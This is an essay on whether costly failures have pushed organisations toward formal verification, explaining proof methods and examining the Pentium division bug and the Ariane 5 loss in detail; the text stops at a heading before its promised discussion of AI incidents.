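# Costly failures and the adoption of formal verification: five historical cases and the AI incidents of 2026

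## What formal verification is, and how a failure could lead to it

Formal verification means proving, by machine-checked or exhaustive reasoning, that a piece of hardware or software meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. It is one part of formal methods, the mathematical techniques that engineers use to specify, build and check such systems. Researchers have worked on these techniques since the 1960s, yet most software companies still depend on testing. In *Formal Methods*, Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020) listed successful projects in aviation, railways, cloud computing and elsewhere, but saw no systematic use of formal methods in everyday software development.

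Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, wrote one of the founding papers on proving programs correct. Forty years later, in *Retrospective* (2009), he recalled a general belief in the field that fatal accidents, perhaps followed by an expensive lawsuit, would persuade software managers to consider proof. "This never happened," he wrote.

Five cases help test that verdict: the 1994 division bug in Intel's Pentium processor, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the radiation overdoses from the Therac-25 treatment machine in the 1980s, the railway accidents that came before the proof of signalling software, and the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract (a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by its own rules). People who worry about advanced AI use the term "warning shot" for a limited AI failure that they expect to prompt stronger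 precautions before a worse one. We can judge whether such a failure would push companies towards proof partly by whether any earlier failure has done so.

### Testing some inputs, proving all of them

A program that looks up an entry in a sorted list usually keeps two positions, low and high, and repeatedly computes the position halfway between them. The obvious formula adds the two and divides by two. The documentation of Kani, a tool for checking Rust programs, includes this formula as an exercise because it has a hidden fault. The exercise uses 32-bit whole numbers, which go no higher than 4,294,967,295. If low and high are both 3 billion, their sum of 6 billion does not fit, which programmers call an overflow. Depending on its settings, the program then either halts or continues with a wrong number.

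A tester might try 0 and 10, then 3 and 8, then 100 and 5,000, and get the right answer each time. There are about 18 billion billion possible pairs, too many to try them all. Drawing pairs at random from the whole range would reveal the overflow almost at once, since about half of all pairs cause it, but people tend to test with lists of ordinary size. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported the same mistake in code he had written for the Java standard library. The mistake was there for about nine years before it broke someone's program, because it only shows up in lists of roughly a billion entries or more.

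The usual repair is to compute low + (high − low)/2, which provably never overflows. If low is no greater than high, then high − low is not negative, and half of it is no larger than the whole. Adding that half to low therefore gives at most high, which already fits in 32 bits. This short argument covers all such pairs, some nine billion billion of them, including those that nobody would think to test. *Formal Methods in Industry*, a December 2024 survey by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, draws this distinction between proof and testing, which can reveal a faulty run but can never show that none exists.

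### Three kinds of proof

Theorem proving means building a logical proof with a program that checks every step. This way of reasoning about software goes back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), which works through a program that divides x by y by repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q of zero. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds one to q. At the start, x = r + y × q is true. Each round lowers r by y and raises y × q by y, so the equation stays true. When the loop stops, the equation still holds and r is smaller than y, so q and r are the correct quotient and remainder. Modern proof checkers such as Lean, which is also a programming language, handle much larger arguments. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes a compression library that Kim Morrison, a core Lean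 developer, built in about two months this year with an AI coding tool. The library's main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any input under one gibibyte returns exactly the original. Theorem provers can handle systems with infinitely many states, but someone who knows the subject usually has to guide the proof.

Model checking, which needs less labour, automatically searches all reachable states of a model for a violation of some property. The user supplies the model and the property, and the tool returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, which is a step-by-step run of the system that ends in the violation. The number of states can make this search impractical. A system with 40 on/off switches has about a trillion states, and realistic systems can exceed any computer's memory. Kani, a tool from Amazon Web Services, uses a variant that follows each loop only up to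 a fixed number of rounds and turns the problem into one large logical formula for a solver. In *Kani*, Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tried it on a short function that finds the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. The loop never runs more than 93 rounds, yet the check had not finished after an hour. When they added by hand a fact that stays true in every round, the tool finished in 0.54 seconds, but it proved only the weaker claim that the result is greater than zero. Kani's *Getting started* lists three possible outcomes: a proof, a counterexample, or a computer that runs out of resources.

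Abstract interpretation gives up precision so that it can handle large programs. It over-approximates every possible run of a program, so any error it excludes cannot occur. *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* explains that if a larger set containing all real runs is safe, the real runs are safe too. Suppose a list has at most 1,000 entries, so that low and high each lie between 0 and 999. Their sum then lies between 0 and 1,998 and cannot overflow, which the analysis establishes without checking individual pairs of values. The lost precision causes false alarms. If the analysis tracks only the range of each variable, high − low appears to run from −999 to 999, and the tool warns of a negative number that never occurs, because the search stops before low passes high. According to Huisman and colleagues, engineers have used one such tool, Astrée, on parts of the Airbus A380's software.

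### What a proof leaves open

The guarantee that the repaired midpoint formula never overflows assumes that low is no greater than high, so it does not cover a caller who passes the two numbers in the wrong order. A function that always returned zero would never overflow either, so the verification must also show that the result is the midpoint. Delmas and colleagues warn of a worse problem, in which the user assumes something impossible and the tool then accepts any claim, because no case remains in which the claim could fail.

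Bloch found the midpoint fault in a binary search that Jon Bentley had published in a well-known programming book, proved correct and then tested. Bentley's proof assumed that the midpoint line computes the average of two numbers. This is true of mathematical integers, but not of computer integers once they grow large enough. Hoare had addressed this problem in 1969, when he set out three ways a machine might handle overflow and asked that a proof relying on one of them list it as a precondition. He also acknowledged that his division proof guarantees the answer only if the program finishes, which it never does when y is zero.

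A proof also depends on the tools beneath the program working correctly. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test that ran the compression library about 105 million times on machine-generated inputs. The test found no memory fault in the library itself, but it did find a weakness in a part that nobody had proved correct and a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software on which every Lean program runs. The proof checker can have flaws too. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July describe a fix for a flaw that could have let the checker accept a false theorem, and the notes for 28 July describe another.

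Formal verification can still be worthwhile despite these limits, but they matter when someone cites a disaster to argue for it. A proof would have prevented a given failure only if someone had thought to specify the property that was violated, and if the proof's assumptions had held at the time.

### What an organisation can do after a failure

Proof is only one possible response to a failure, and rarely the cheapest. The organisation can repair the defect and change nothing else. It can also test more, which Hoare thought was the normal reaction. His example was the 1996 rocket, whose managers reasoned, on what he called reasonable grounds, that they would easily have corrected the bad code before launch if a test had exercised it. Or the organisation can add procedures, such as extra reviews, documents and signatures. The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) found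 that developers of critical systems already did far more reviewing, documentation and testing than commercial developers, but used the same underlying methods and had similarly low rates of success.

A company can also settle with the victims, which compensates them without changing the product. Hoare doubted that the courts would do more, because a company could always answer that it had followed the state of the art. By that reasoning, a company gains little in court from being the first in its industry to prove its software correct.

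The case for the remaining option, proof, is strongest where failures must be extremely rare. In *Why Engineers Should Consider Formal Methods*, written at NASA, Holloway (1997) calculates that measuring a failure probability of one in a billion for a one-hour mission would take more than a billion hours of testing, or 114,000 years. Holloway advocated formal methods, but thought that the usual argument from this limit of testing to formal methods begged the question, because it recommends them as the most rigorous way of avoiding faults and assumes that rigour works. Reasoning from an accident to formal methods has the same gap. The accident shows that the old methods missed something, but not that proof is the best replacement, so a manager who responds by ordering more tests is not being irrational.

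Most organisations will do several of these things at once, and some will commission a proof and then forget about it. Only lasting verification investment counts here, meaning staff, tools, standards or routine proof work still in place about ten years after the failure. The ten years matter because verification work can end when the academic behind it moves on. Huisman and colleagues observe that many success stories in the field depended on one academic who pushed hard for the method and built the relationship with the company.

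### Features that might make the difference

Three features of a failure could plausibly separate those that lead to lasting investment from those that do not.

The most obvious way a failure could lead to formal verification is through its cost, but who bears the cost matters more than the total. Hoare cited a US Department of Commerce estimate that programming errors cost the world economy tens of billions of dollars a year, and noted that users bear most of this in small, frequent losses. A company has little reason to pay for formal verification when its customers bear the losses.

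Attributability is how clearly people can trace a failure to one identifiable defect and to one responsible party. An identifiable defect gives engineers something to specify, and a single responsible party gives someone a reason to pay for verification. A failure can have a clear defect without a clear responsible party. When London's ambulance dispatch system collapsed in 1992, the immediate technical cause was a memory leak in a small piece of code, but responsibility was unclear. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) also describes intense time pressure, a tight budget, outdated hardware and a service that underestimated the job. It cites reports of 20 to 30 deaths and adds that the human impact is difficult to assess.

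A failure can be irrecoverable because the harm is irreversible, as with a death or a destroyed rocket, or because the maker cannot cheaply correct the product after release, as with a chip without updatable logic. A faulty chip may injure no one and still force its maker to replace every unit, whereas software that has killed someone may need only a one-line change. Unrepairable products should do more to drive the adoption of formal verification if makers usually skip proof because repairs are cheap, but deaths should do more if managers act out of shock and shame.

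### How to tell whether the failure was the reason

Five cases are too few to settle this by counting. Splitting irrecoverability in two gives four features, and treating each as either present or absent gives sixteen combinations, so most combinations will have no case.

The cases are not a random sample either. Bernardi and colleagues say they chose failures for their teaching that were recent enough to interest students and had a well-documented cost and an identified root cause. Those criteria come close to two of the features under test. The famous failures will be costly and attributable whatever happened afterwards, because that is how they became famous. The stories are also used to motivate students. A Paris university course on abstract interpretation by Miné (2020), in *Introduction*, opens with a list of them under the heading "Motivation", including deaths and dollar losses.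 Bernardi and colleagues also point out that a failure prevented by verification leaves hardly any measurable trace.

Hoare's 1969 paper already argued for proof from the consequences of error, "a lost spacecraft, a collapsed building, a crashed aeroplane, or a world war", long before the failures of the 1980s and 1990s that people now cite for it. Abstract interpretation dates from 1977 and 1979, according to the references in Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation*. Hoare (1996) credited dire warnings about software in aircraft, weapons and nuclear plants with triggering research on program correctness, but judged that the problem had turned out "far less serious than predicted". So fear of a disaster can start the work even if no disaster happens, and a company that adopts proof two years after an accident may only be finishing work it began before the accident.

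Showing that a failure caused an organisation to adopt formal verification requires three pieces of evidence: what verification work, staff and tools it had before the failure; what changed afterwards, and whether the change was still in place ten years later; and who says the failure was the reason. The best source is someone who approved the spending and wrote about it near the time. A researcher who retells the story decades later to introduce a new method is a weaker source, however honest. The remark that proof would have caught the bug is weaker still, because although it is often true, it doesn't show what the company did next.

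Organisations can also adopt formal methods for reasons other than an accident, so those explanations need checking too. Amazon's cloud division began using a formal specification language in 2011, which Huisman and colleagues attribute to contractual obligations. In aviation, the certification rules recognise formal methods.

Hoare knew the field well, having worked in the computer industry from 1960 to 1968, then in universities, and after 1999 at Microsoft Research, but he was speaking of software managers in general and gave a single example. His account is also less negative than its most quotable line. He thought the software industry did become interested in verification because of attacks by hackers, which from time to time shut down commercial activity around the world at an estimated cost of $4 billion each time. Those attacks were costly failures too, but unlike accidents, they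 came from people looking for inputs that no reasonable test would include, so managers could not give their usual answer that more testing would have been enough.

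## The Pentium division bug of 1994

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993. In October 1994 a mathematician noticed that it sometimes divided wrongly, and by the end of the year Intel had agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million. By 2009 Intel's engineers were using proof in place of most testing for a large part of a new processor. If any famous failure contradicts Hoare's verdict, it is probably this one, provided the bug was the reason Intel turned to proof.

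### How the chip divides

The Pentium's predecessor, the Intel 486, used a binary form of long division, producing one binary digit of the answer per clock cycle. For the Pentium, Intel chose a faster algorithm called SRT, named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s. Intel's version works in base 4, so each step produces two binary digits.

At each step the chip looks up the next digit of the quotient in a table, subtracts that digit times the divisor from the remainder, and multiplies the result by 4. The digit can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the negative digits allow a later step to correct an earlier overshoot. For example, if someone dividing 870 by 30 in decimal guesses 3 for the tens digit, they subtract 900, which is 30 too much. Choosing −1 as the next digit corrects this, since 30 − 1 = 29. Because each digit only has to be close, the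 chip can choose it from rough values of the remainder (seven bits) and the divisor (four bits), which together select one of 2,048 cells in the table.

This self-correction works only if the remainder never exceeds 8/3 of the divisor, because the largest digit is 2. At that limit, subtracting twice the divisor leaves 2/3 of it, and multiplying by 4 brings the remainder back to 8/3, where the next step can do the same. A larger remainder would grow with every step. Cells beyond the limit should never be used, and Intel filled them with 0. The bug was that some cells just inside the limit held 0 when they should have held 2.

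The standard example is 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, found by Tim Coe, a chip designer at Vitesse Semiconductor. The correct answer is about 1.33382045, but a faulty Pentium gives about 1.33373907. The chip first scales both numbers by powers of two to put them between 1 and 2, at about 1.000365 and 1.4999995. The first quotient digit is 1, which leaves a remainder of −0.49963. The chip multiplies this by 4 to get −1.99854, so the second digit is −1. It goes on choosing valid digits through the eighth step. By then the remainder is about 3.943, which is 2.63 times the divisor, just under the limit of 2.67. The ninth digit should be 2, but the table cell holds 0.

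The chip then subtracts nothing and multiplies by 4, which gives 15.77. The register can hold only values from −8 up to 8, so the number wraps round by 16 and becomes −0.23. That is a legal remainder, so the later steps run normally and the chip signals no error. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, showed that for divisors like this one the effect is the same as subtracting 4 from the remainder. At the ninth step, this is equivalent to subtracting 256 from the original dividend. Multiplying the faulty answer by 3,145,727 does give 4,195,579, which is 256 too low.

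### Why the table was wrong

Adding long numbers is slow, because a carry may have to travel through every digit. To avoid this delay, the Pentium stores the remainder as two numbers whose sum is the true value, and adds only their leading bits when it consults the table. The truncated sum can point to the cell just below the correct one. Designers must therefore lower some of the table's boundaries by one cell, but they must not lower the top boundary, which separates the cells that hold 2 from the empty ones.

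Intel evidently lowered it anyway. In *Intel's $475 million error*, Ken Shirriff (2024) reconstructed the table by examining the transistors of a faulty Pentium under a microscope. He found 16 missing entries, of which five can cause errors. The other eleven are harmless because the values elsewhere in the table happen to keep the remainder from reaching them. Intel's 1994 paper had attributed the bug to a script that left out a few entries when copying the finished table into the chip. Shirriff rejected this because the 16 gaps follow the line that results from the mathematical mistake, and he suspected that the "script" was the program that had generated the table. Pratt had raised the same suspicion from the pattern of wrong answers alone.

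If Shirriff is right, comparing the chip with the designers' table would have found nothing, because the designers' table was itself wrong. The Pentium had a self-test that confirmed its table held the intended values. Only a specification taken from the mathematics of division would have exposed the mistake.

Random testing was also unlikely to find the bug, since only about one in nine billion random divisions goes wrong. Pratt added that engineers who believe a table cell is unreachable will not write a test for it. He also thought that checking a proof by hand could do harm by making a machine-checked proof seem unnecessary. Robert Colwell, the architect of Intel's later Pentium Pro, wrote that the engineers did have a proof that a last-minute change to the table was safe, but that the proof was faulty. Shirriff doubts this story because Colwell says the Pentium inherited its table from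 the 486, which had none.

### 27,000 years or 24 days

Intel found the fault in testing in May or June 1994, after the chip had gone on sale, and corrected the design without announcing it. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. Three Pentium computers gave a wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441, while an older machine gave the correct one. Intel's support line dismissed his report, so he emailed a dozen magazines and individuals. *Electronic Engineering Times*, a trade paper, reported the bug on 7 November and CNN on 22 November. Intel was then offering replacements only to customers who could persuade it that they needed the accuracy.

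Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would get a wrong result once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers and also made competing chips, estimated once in 24 days. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (Gwennap, 1994) compared the assumptions behind the two estimates. Intel assumed 1,000 divisions a day and an error rate of one in nine billion divisions. IBM assumed 4.2 million divisions a day and an error rate of one in 100 million, arguing that real data contain many numbers just below a whole number, such as 2.9999995, which are much more likely to trigger the fault.

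Gwennap thought IBM's daily figure was ludicrous, because a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates. He was more worried about engineers, whose programs might do 100 million divisions a day and produce a wrong answer every three months. He thought mathematicians should treat their past Pentium calculations as suspect. Pratt's experiments also showed how much the error rate depends on the data. When he divided small whole numbers that he had each reduced by a millionth, about one division in 400 was off by at least one part in a million. Even so, Shirriff concluded thirty years later that Nicely was apparently the only person to have noticed the bug in actual use.

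On 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers. About a week later Intel offered to replace any flawed chip on request, and it took a charge of $475 million against its 1994 revenue. Before that offer, Gwennap had expected the restricted replacement scheme to cost less than $10 million. Most of the loss therefore came from the public reaction and Intel's early refusals, and hardly any from the chip's wrong answers. Intel bore the loss itself, and nobody could dispute that the defect was Intel's. Ken Shoemaker, a Pentium engineer, suggested that the outcry was so strong because anyone could type the division into a spreadsheet and see the mistake.

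Programs could avoid the bug by checking each divisor and, if it might trigger the error, multiplying the dividend and divisor by 7/8 before dividing. This leaves the quotient unchanged and slows the program by less than 5%, but it helped only people who obtained new versions of their software. Intel could not correct chips after sale because the Pentium's built-in instructions were stored in permanent memory.

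### Proofs by academics and at AMD

Researchers quickly took up the bug as a test case. Bryant (1996), in *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit*, set out to show that Intel could have caught it with existing methods. His specification covered a single step of the division. If the magnitude of the remainder is at most 8/3 of the divisor before the step, it must be so afterwards, and the new remainder must equal 4 × (old remainder − quotient digit × divisor). As in Hoare's 1969 proof, a property that holds at the start and is preserved by every step holds for the whole division.

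Intel had published little about the circuit, so Bryant built a version of about 1,100 logic gates from Coe's reconstruction, along with a larger checking circuit. He used binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that represent a circuit's output for all inputs at once. In about ten minutes on a workstation, the check succeeded with the correct table and failed when he changed the five entries from 2 to 0. He also had the computer generate a correct table directly from the specification. The proof did not cover rounding or exponents, and Bryant said that existing tools were far from able to verify a complete floating-point unit, the part of a chip that calculates with fractional and very large numbers. He argued for using them on selected parts by comparing the cost of the proof with Intel's $475 million charge for the bug.

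In *Verifying the SRT Division Algorithm Using Theorem Proving Techniques*, Clarke, German and Zhao (1996) treated a similar circuit as a set of algebraic relations on real numbers. Their theorem prover, Analytica, could do much of the algebra itself, so it needed less human guidance than general-purpose provers. Ruess, Shankar and Srivas used another prover, PVS, to show that SRT division works in any base, so their proof covers a whole family of designs.

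Those proofs concerned models of Intel's divider. AMD, Intel's main rival, obtained a proof for its own K5 processor, which divides by running a short program. The program estimates the reciprocal of the divisor, refines the estimate twice, and builds the quotient from four pieces. In *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program*, Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998) used the theorem prover ACL2 to prove that the result is always the exact quotient correctly rounded to the requested precision, and that no intermediate value overflows its register. They assumed that the chip's adder, multiplier and rounding circuit worked, and they covered special values such as infinities by exhaustive testing.

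The introduction to their paper gives a technical motive. The K5's method broke the assumptions of standard SRT theory, so the textbooks could not assure anyone that it rounded correctly. The timing also suggests a connection to Intel's recall, since the journal received the paper in March 1996, little more than a year later. AMD had mocked the Pentium's arithmetic in its advertisements and may have wanted to avoid a similar mistake, but this is a guess. AMD continued the work. In *A Mechanically Verified Commercial SRT Divider*, Russinoff proved the integer divider of its Llano processor correct, down to the design description from which engineers derive the circuit.

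### Floating-point proof at Intel

Intel had some formal verification before the bug became public. The title of Fix's 2008 chapter, *Fifteen Years of Formal Property Verification in Intel*, suggests a start around 1993. *Formal Property Verification*, a set of study notes and a weaker source, also places in-house tools at Intel, IBM, Motorola and others in the early 1990s. The evidence for floating-point proofs begins later. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) traces the earliest concerted effort to the Pentium Pro, the chip that followed the Pentium, and describes it as essentially a one-off research project to find out whether such proofs were feasible on an industrial design.

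The Pentium 4, launched in 2000, was the first chip for which Intel's product developers did formal verification themselves. Bentley (2001), in *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor*, reported over 10,000 proofs, which the team reran as the design changed. The proofs exposed more than 100 of the 7,855 logic errors that Intel recorded before sending the design for manufacture, including about 20 that Bentley believed no other check before manufacture would have found. One of these was in multiplication and affected roughly one in 500 million trillion random pairs of inputs. Testing was unlikely to find such an error, since all the simulation that Intel ran on the design amounted to about two minutes of work for a finished chip. If an error like that had reached customers, Bentley wrote, Intel would have faced the prospect of a recall like the one in 1994.

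Intel went further with the Core i7, its flagship processor when Kaivola and colleagues wrote. The proofs covered the execution cluster, which carries out the computation for each of more than 2,700 basic operations. They relied mainly on symbolic simulation, which feeds the circuit variables instead of the particular zeros and ones used in ordinary simulation. If the inputs to a gate are a and b, its output might be the expression "a and b", which the tool compares with the specification for every value of a and b in one run. A single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs, far too many to simulate one at a time.

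Intel still ran simple tests early in the project and a moderate number of stress tests. It dropped coverage-driven testing, its main method, in which engineers list interesting situations and run random tests until they have hit most of them. The proofs took about twenty person-years, and the team was about the size of an ordinary testing team, "perhaps slightly on the high side". Tests of the complete design caught two errors in the cluster that the proofs had missed. Three more reached the first manufactured chips, the fewest for any cluster, and Intel corrected them before production.

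In three of these five cases the specification was wrong, and in the other two the team had not finished the relevant proof in time. One of the wrong specifications and its circuit design came from an earlier project and lacked the same intended change, so the design matched the specification.

Intel's verification work continued well beyond ten years, so it clearly meets the definition of lasting verification investment. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), a paper by Intel engineers, describes comprehensive formal verification of execution engines as standard practice in virtually all Core processor projects of the previous two decades.

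### Whether the bug was the reason

Several people connect Intel's proofs with the bug. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), both at Intel, told a conference that formal verification of arithmetic had been a focus there "ever since" the division bug. McLellan's *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (2019), written for a company that sells verification tools, reports on a talk by Intel. In his account, Intel's management responded to the bug with "don't ever let this happen again", and the proofs began in 1996. Both accounts date from about 25 years after the bug, and neither comes from someone who approved the spending. Bentley's comparison with the 1994 recall, written in 2001, shows that Intel's engineers had it in mind. But he wrote that Intel used formal verification widely on the Pentium 4 because the field had matured.

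Better tools are therefore a serious rival explanation. They account well for the growth from a research project to routine use, but less well for the start. Kaivola and colleagues credit their success on the Core i7 largely to reusable proof code and strategies already tried on previous chips. But Bryant needed only ten minutes of computing to check the division step, and he noted that suitable prototype tools had existed at universities for over five years. Intel's designers could probably have caught the error in 1993 if someone had decided that the table needed a proof.

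Chips were also becoming more complicated. The Pentium had 3.1 million transistors and the Pentium 4 had 42 million, and Intel found 350% more logic errors before manufacture in the Pentium 4 than in the Pentium Pro. This complexity would have pushed Intel to check its designs harder even without the recall, and most of the extra effort went into testing. Bentley says his team chose floating-point arithmetic and instruction decoding for its proofs partly because errors in those areas had previously escaped into released chips, so complexity alone does not explain why the proofs began with arithmetic.

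Arithmetic is also unusually easy to specify. A 1985 international standard defines the correct result of a floating-point division, and Bryant listed a clean specification as one of three criteria for choosing what to verify. On the Core i7, the hardest specifications to write were those for internal operations that lacked precise documentation. This helps explain why proof spread unevenly within Intel. In *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream*, KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues (2022) describe a campaign to introduce formal verification in Intel's graphics group and ask why adoption was still so low. But division was just as easy to specify before 1994, and Intel still shipped the Pentium without a machine-checked proof of it.

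The bug probably determined when Intel began to prove its arithmetic correct and how much priority the work had, while the tools and the ease of specification limited how far it could go. Kaivola and colleagues explain that when engineers add proof on top of full testing, the tests find most of the errors and get most of the credit, so proof looks like a poor investment. Intel's projects therefore used proof routinely only where an uncaught problem would be "so visible and costly" that the extra effort was justified. The 1994 bug gave Intel an example of such a problem. Without it, Intel might still have reached floating-point proofs a few years later, since it already had people working on formal verification.

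### Intel's other bugs

Other Intel bugs had much smaller consequences. Some early 386 processors multiplied incorrectly at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed. Intel could not repair those chips either, but it sold them with a label restricting them to 16-bit software, and according to Shirriff the affair was soon forgotten. The cause was an electrical weakness in the layout, which a proof about the chip's logic would not have revealed.

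In 1997 users learned of the "F00F" bug, in which one invalid instruction made a Pentium freeze until someone restarted it. Operating system makers solved the problem with an update. The bug is not one of the two events that McLellan says changed Intel's attitude to verification.

By then Intel also had a cheaper way to correct some errors. The Pentium Pro of 1995 could load up to 60 replacement instructions into its microcode, the internal programs that carry out complex instructions. Intel had designed this feature for debugging, and Shirriff says the division bug made the company realise its value for repairs. The 1994 failure therefore encouraged Intel to prove more of its arithmetic and also made some later errors less expensive to miss.

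The second event on McLellan's list is Spectre, a class of security flaws that became public in 2018 and affected almost every modern processor. Intel has used microcode patches against it, yet it too led to new verification work. Bar Kama and Kaivola used the existing symbolic simulation to check whether an operation's output could contain data that should not be there. Many operations have no fully defined result, for instance after a division by zero, so the engineers had no complete specification to check against. Instead they looked at which input variables appeared in the output. Of about 2,000 operations, 2.2% failed the check, and within six to eight weeks the engineers had found several previously unknown potential leaks. Intel could work this quickly because it had spent more than twenty years building the tools to prove its arithmetic correct.

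## The loss of Ariane 5 in 1996

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up over French Guiana. The European Space Agency and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), came out within seven weeks and traced the loss to a number too large for its 16 bits of storage. The accident led to a commercial tool that can prove that a program has no such errors, although engineers disagreed about whether a proof would have saved the rocket.

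### An overflow in a program that had no purpose

Ariane 5 steered using data from an inertial reference system, a unit of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One sent data to the main on-board computer, and the other ran alongside as a backup. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, especially the software.

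That software included an alignment program, which finds the direction of gravity and of north while the rocket stands still on the launch pad. On Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode. This let controllers restart an interrupted countdown without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more, and they had done so once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need this feature, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The program therefore ran for about 40 seconds of flight, although its results were meaningless after liftoff.

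One of those results, the horizontal bias, depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program calculated the bias as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.

Lions gave no values for the horizontal bias, but Ken Garlington, who wrote flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, made up an example of such a conversion in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997). He supposed that the bias can lie between −25 and 25 and never exceeds 20 on Ariane 4. To spread this range over all 16 bits, the program multiplies the bias by about 1,310.7. A bias of 20 becomes 26,214, and a bias of 25 becomes 32,767, the largest value that fits. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the bias had risen in proportion, it would have reached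 100, and the converted value would have been about 131,000, four times the limit.

The developers knew that such a conversion could fail. They had identified seven variables that might not fit and had protected four. To keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%, they left the other three unprotected, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this assumption against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's requirements.

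### Both guidance units shut down

About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the conversion failed in the backup unit. It failed in the active unit about a twentieth of a second later, because both ran the same program and measured the same movements. The specification required a unit to report any such software exception, record it and shut down its processor. Lions attributed this rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware faults. Switching to a spare makes sense when a component breaks, but an identical spare contains the same design error.

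The active unit then transmitted a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer calculated a large correction for a deviation that had not happened and swung the nozzles of the boosters and the main engine as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the airflow tore the boosters loose, and the self-destruct system fired.

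The Pentium's division error also ended in an overflow, but the chip did not report it and continued with a wrong remainder. Ariane's software detected its overflow, and the rocket was lost because of how the software responded. Continuing with a wrong number might have done no harm, since the alignment results were no longer needed.

Any realistic simulation of the flight would have revealed the overflow, unlike the Pentium bug, which random tests would almost never have found. The supplier tested the inertial reference units rigorously, but never with the flight path of Ariane 5. The project had planned to include real units in its ground simulations of complete flights. In 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units fully tested and partly because the simulated signals would not be precise enough. After the accident, investigators ran the real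 software with the actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

### The cost and who bore it

Published figures for the loss differ by a factor of about two. The lowest comes from *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* by Gérard Le Lann (1996), a researcher at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. He put the loss at around 1.9 billion French francs, or $370 million, plus a year's delay to the programme. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, gave a figure of half a billion dollars, uninsured, which they attributed to media reports. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld (1998) quoted Robert Baber's estimate of 1.2 billion German marks for the rocket and its payload, roughly $800 million at the time. On the personal web page *Ariane 501*, the software writer orcmid (2004) argued that the published loss was exaggerated.

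Le Lann's figure is probably the safest to use. He gave it within six months of the failure, in the currency of the country that led the work, although he did not say where it came from. By his figure, the loss was somewhat smaller than Intel's $475 million charge. If the rocket was uninsured, the public space agencies presumably bore most of the cost.

Nobody disputed which line of code had failed, but responsibility was harder to assign than in Intel's case. Lions found that partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided which variables to protect, and that the supplier had only followed its specification in designing the unit to shut down.

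### From the inquiry to PolySpace

None of the board's fourteen recommendations called for formal proof. The board wanted the alignment program switched off at lift-off, complete simulations with real equipment before every mission, and sensors that keep sending their best estimate after an error. It also wanted trajectory data in the specifications and outside experts in the reviews. Most of these measures added testing or procedure, which was the ordinary response to a failure.

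One recommendation did describe a job that formal verification can do. The board asked the project to review all flight software, identify every unstated assumption about the values it receives, and verify the range of values that each internal or communication variable can take. The board also preferred to presume software faulty until accepted methods demonstrate that it is correct, and rejected the view that it is correct until someone shows a fault.

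The link from the accident to a verification tool is unusually direct. According to *Verification of Control System Software* (Monniaux and Miné, 2019), a short account first printed in 2014, INRIA researchers were commissioned after the explosion to design an analyser that could detect errors of this kind. They built one called IABC. Gilles Kahn of INRIA had sat on the inquiry board, which may explain why INRIA got the commission, but this is a guess.

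Alain Deutsch, who led the work on IABC, had belonged to the research group of Patrick Cousot, a founder of abstract interpretation. The theory was nearly twenty years old by then, and the accident gave people who already knew it a reason and a budget to apply it to a large industrial program. Cousot (1999) reported in *Abstract Interpretation and Static Analysis* that static analysis, the theory's first application, had reached the stage of industrialisation.

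IABC became the basis of a commercial verifier, PolySpace, and Deutsch joined the company that sold it, PolySpace Technologies. The engineering software company MathWorks later bought PolySpace Technologies. PolySpace's customers included EADS, a prime contractor for European launchers. MathWorks' *EADS Ensures Launch Vehicle Dependability* describes how EADS used the tool to check 100,000 lines of Ada, the language of the failed conversion, including code from subcontractors. This is a vendor's undated success story, so it is weak evidence of how much the tool helped, and it does not establish how long EADS kept using it. But the product was still in use eighteen years after the accident, when Monniaux and Miné described it, so it at least meets the definition of lasting verification investment.

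### How interval analysis finds the overflow

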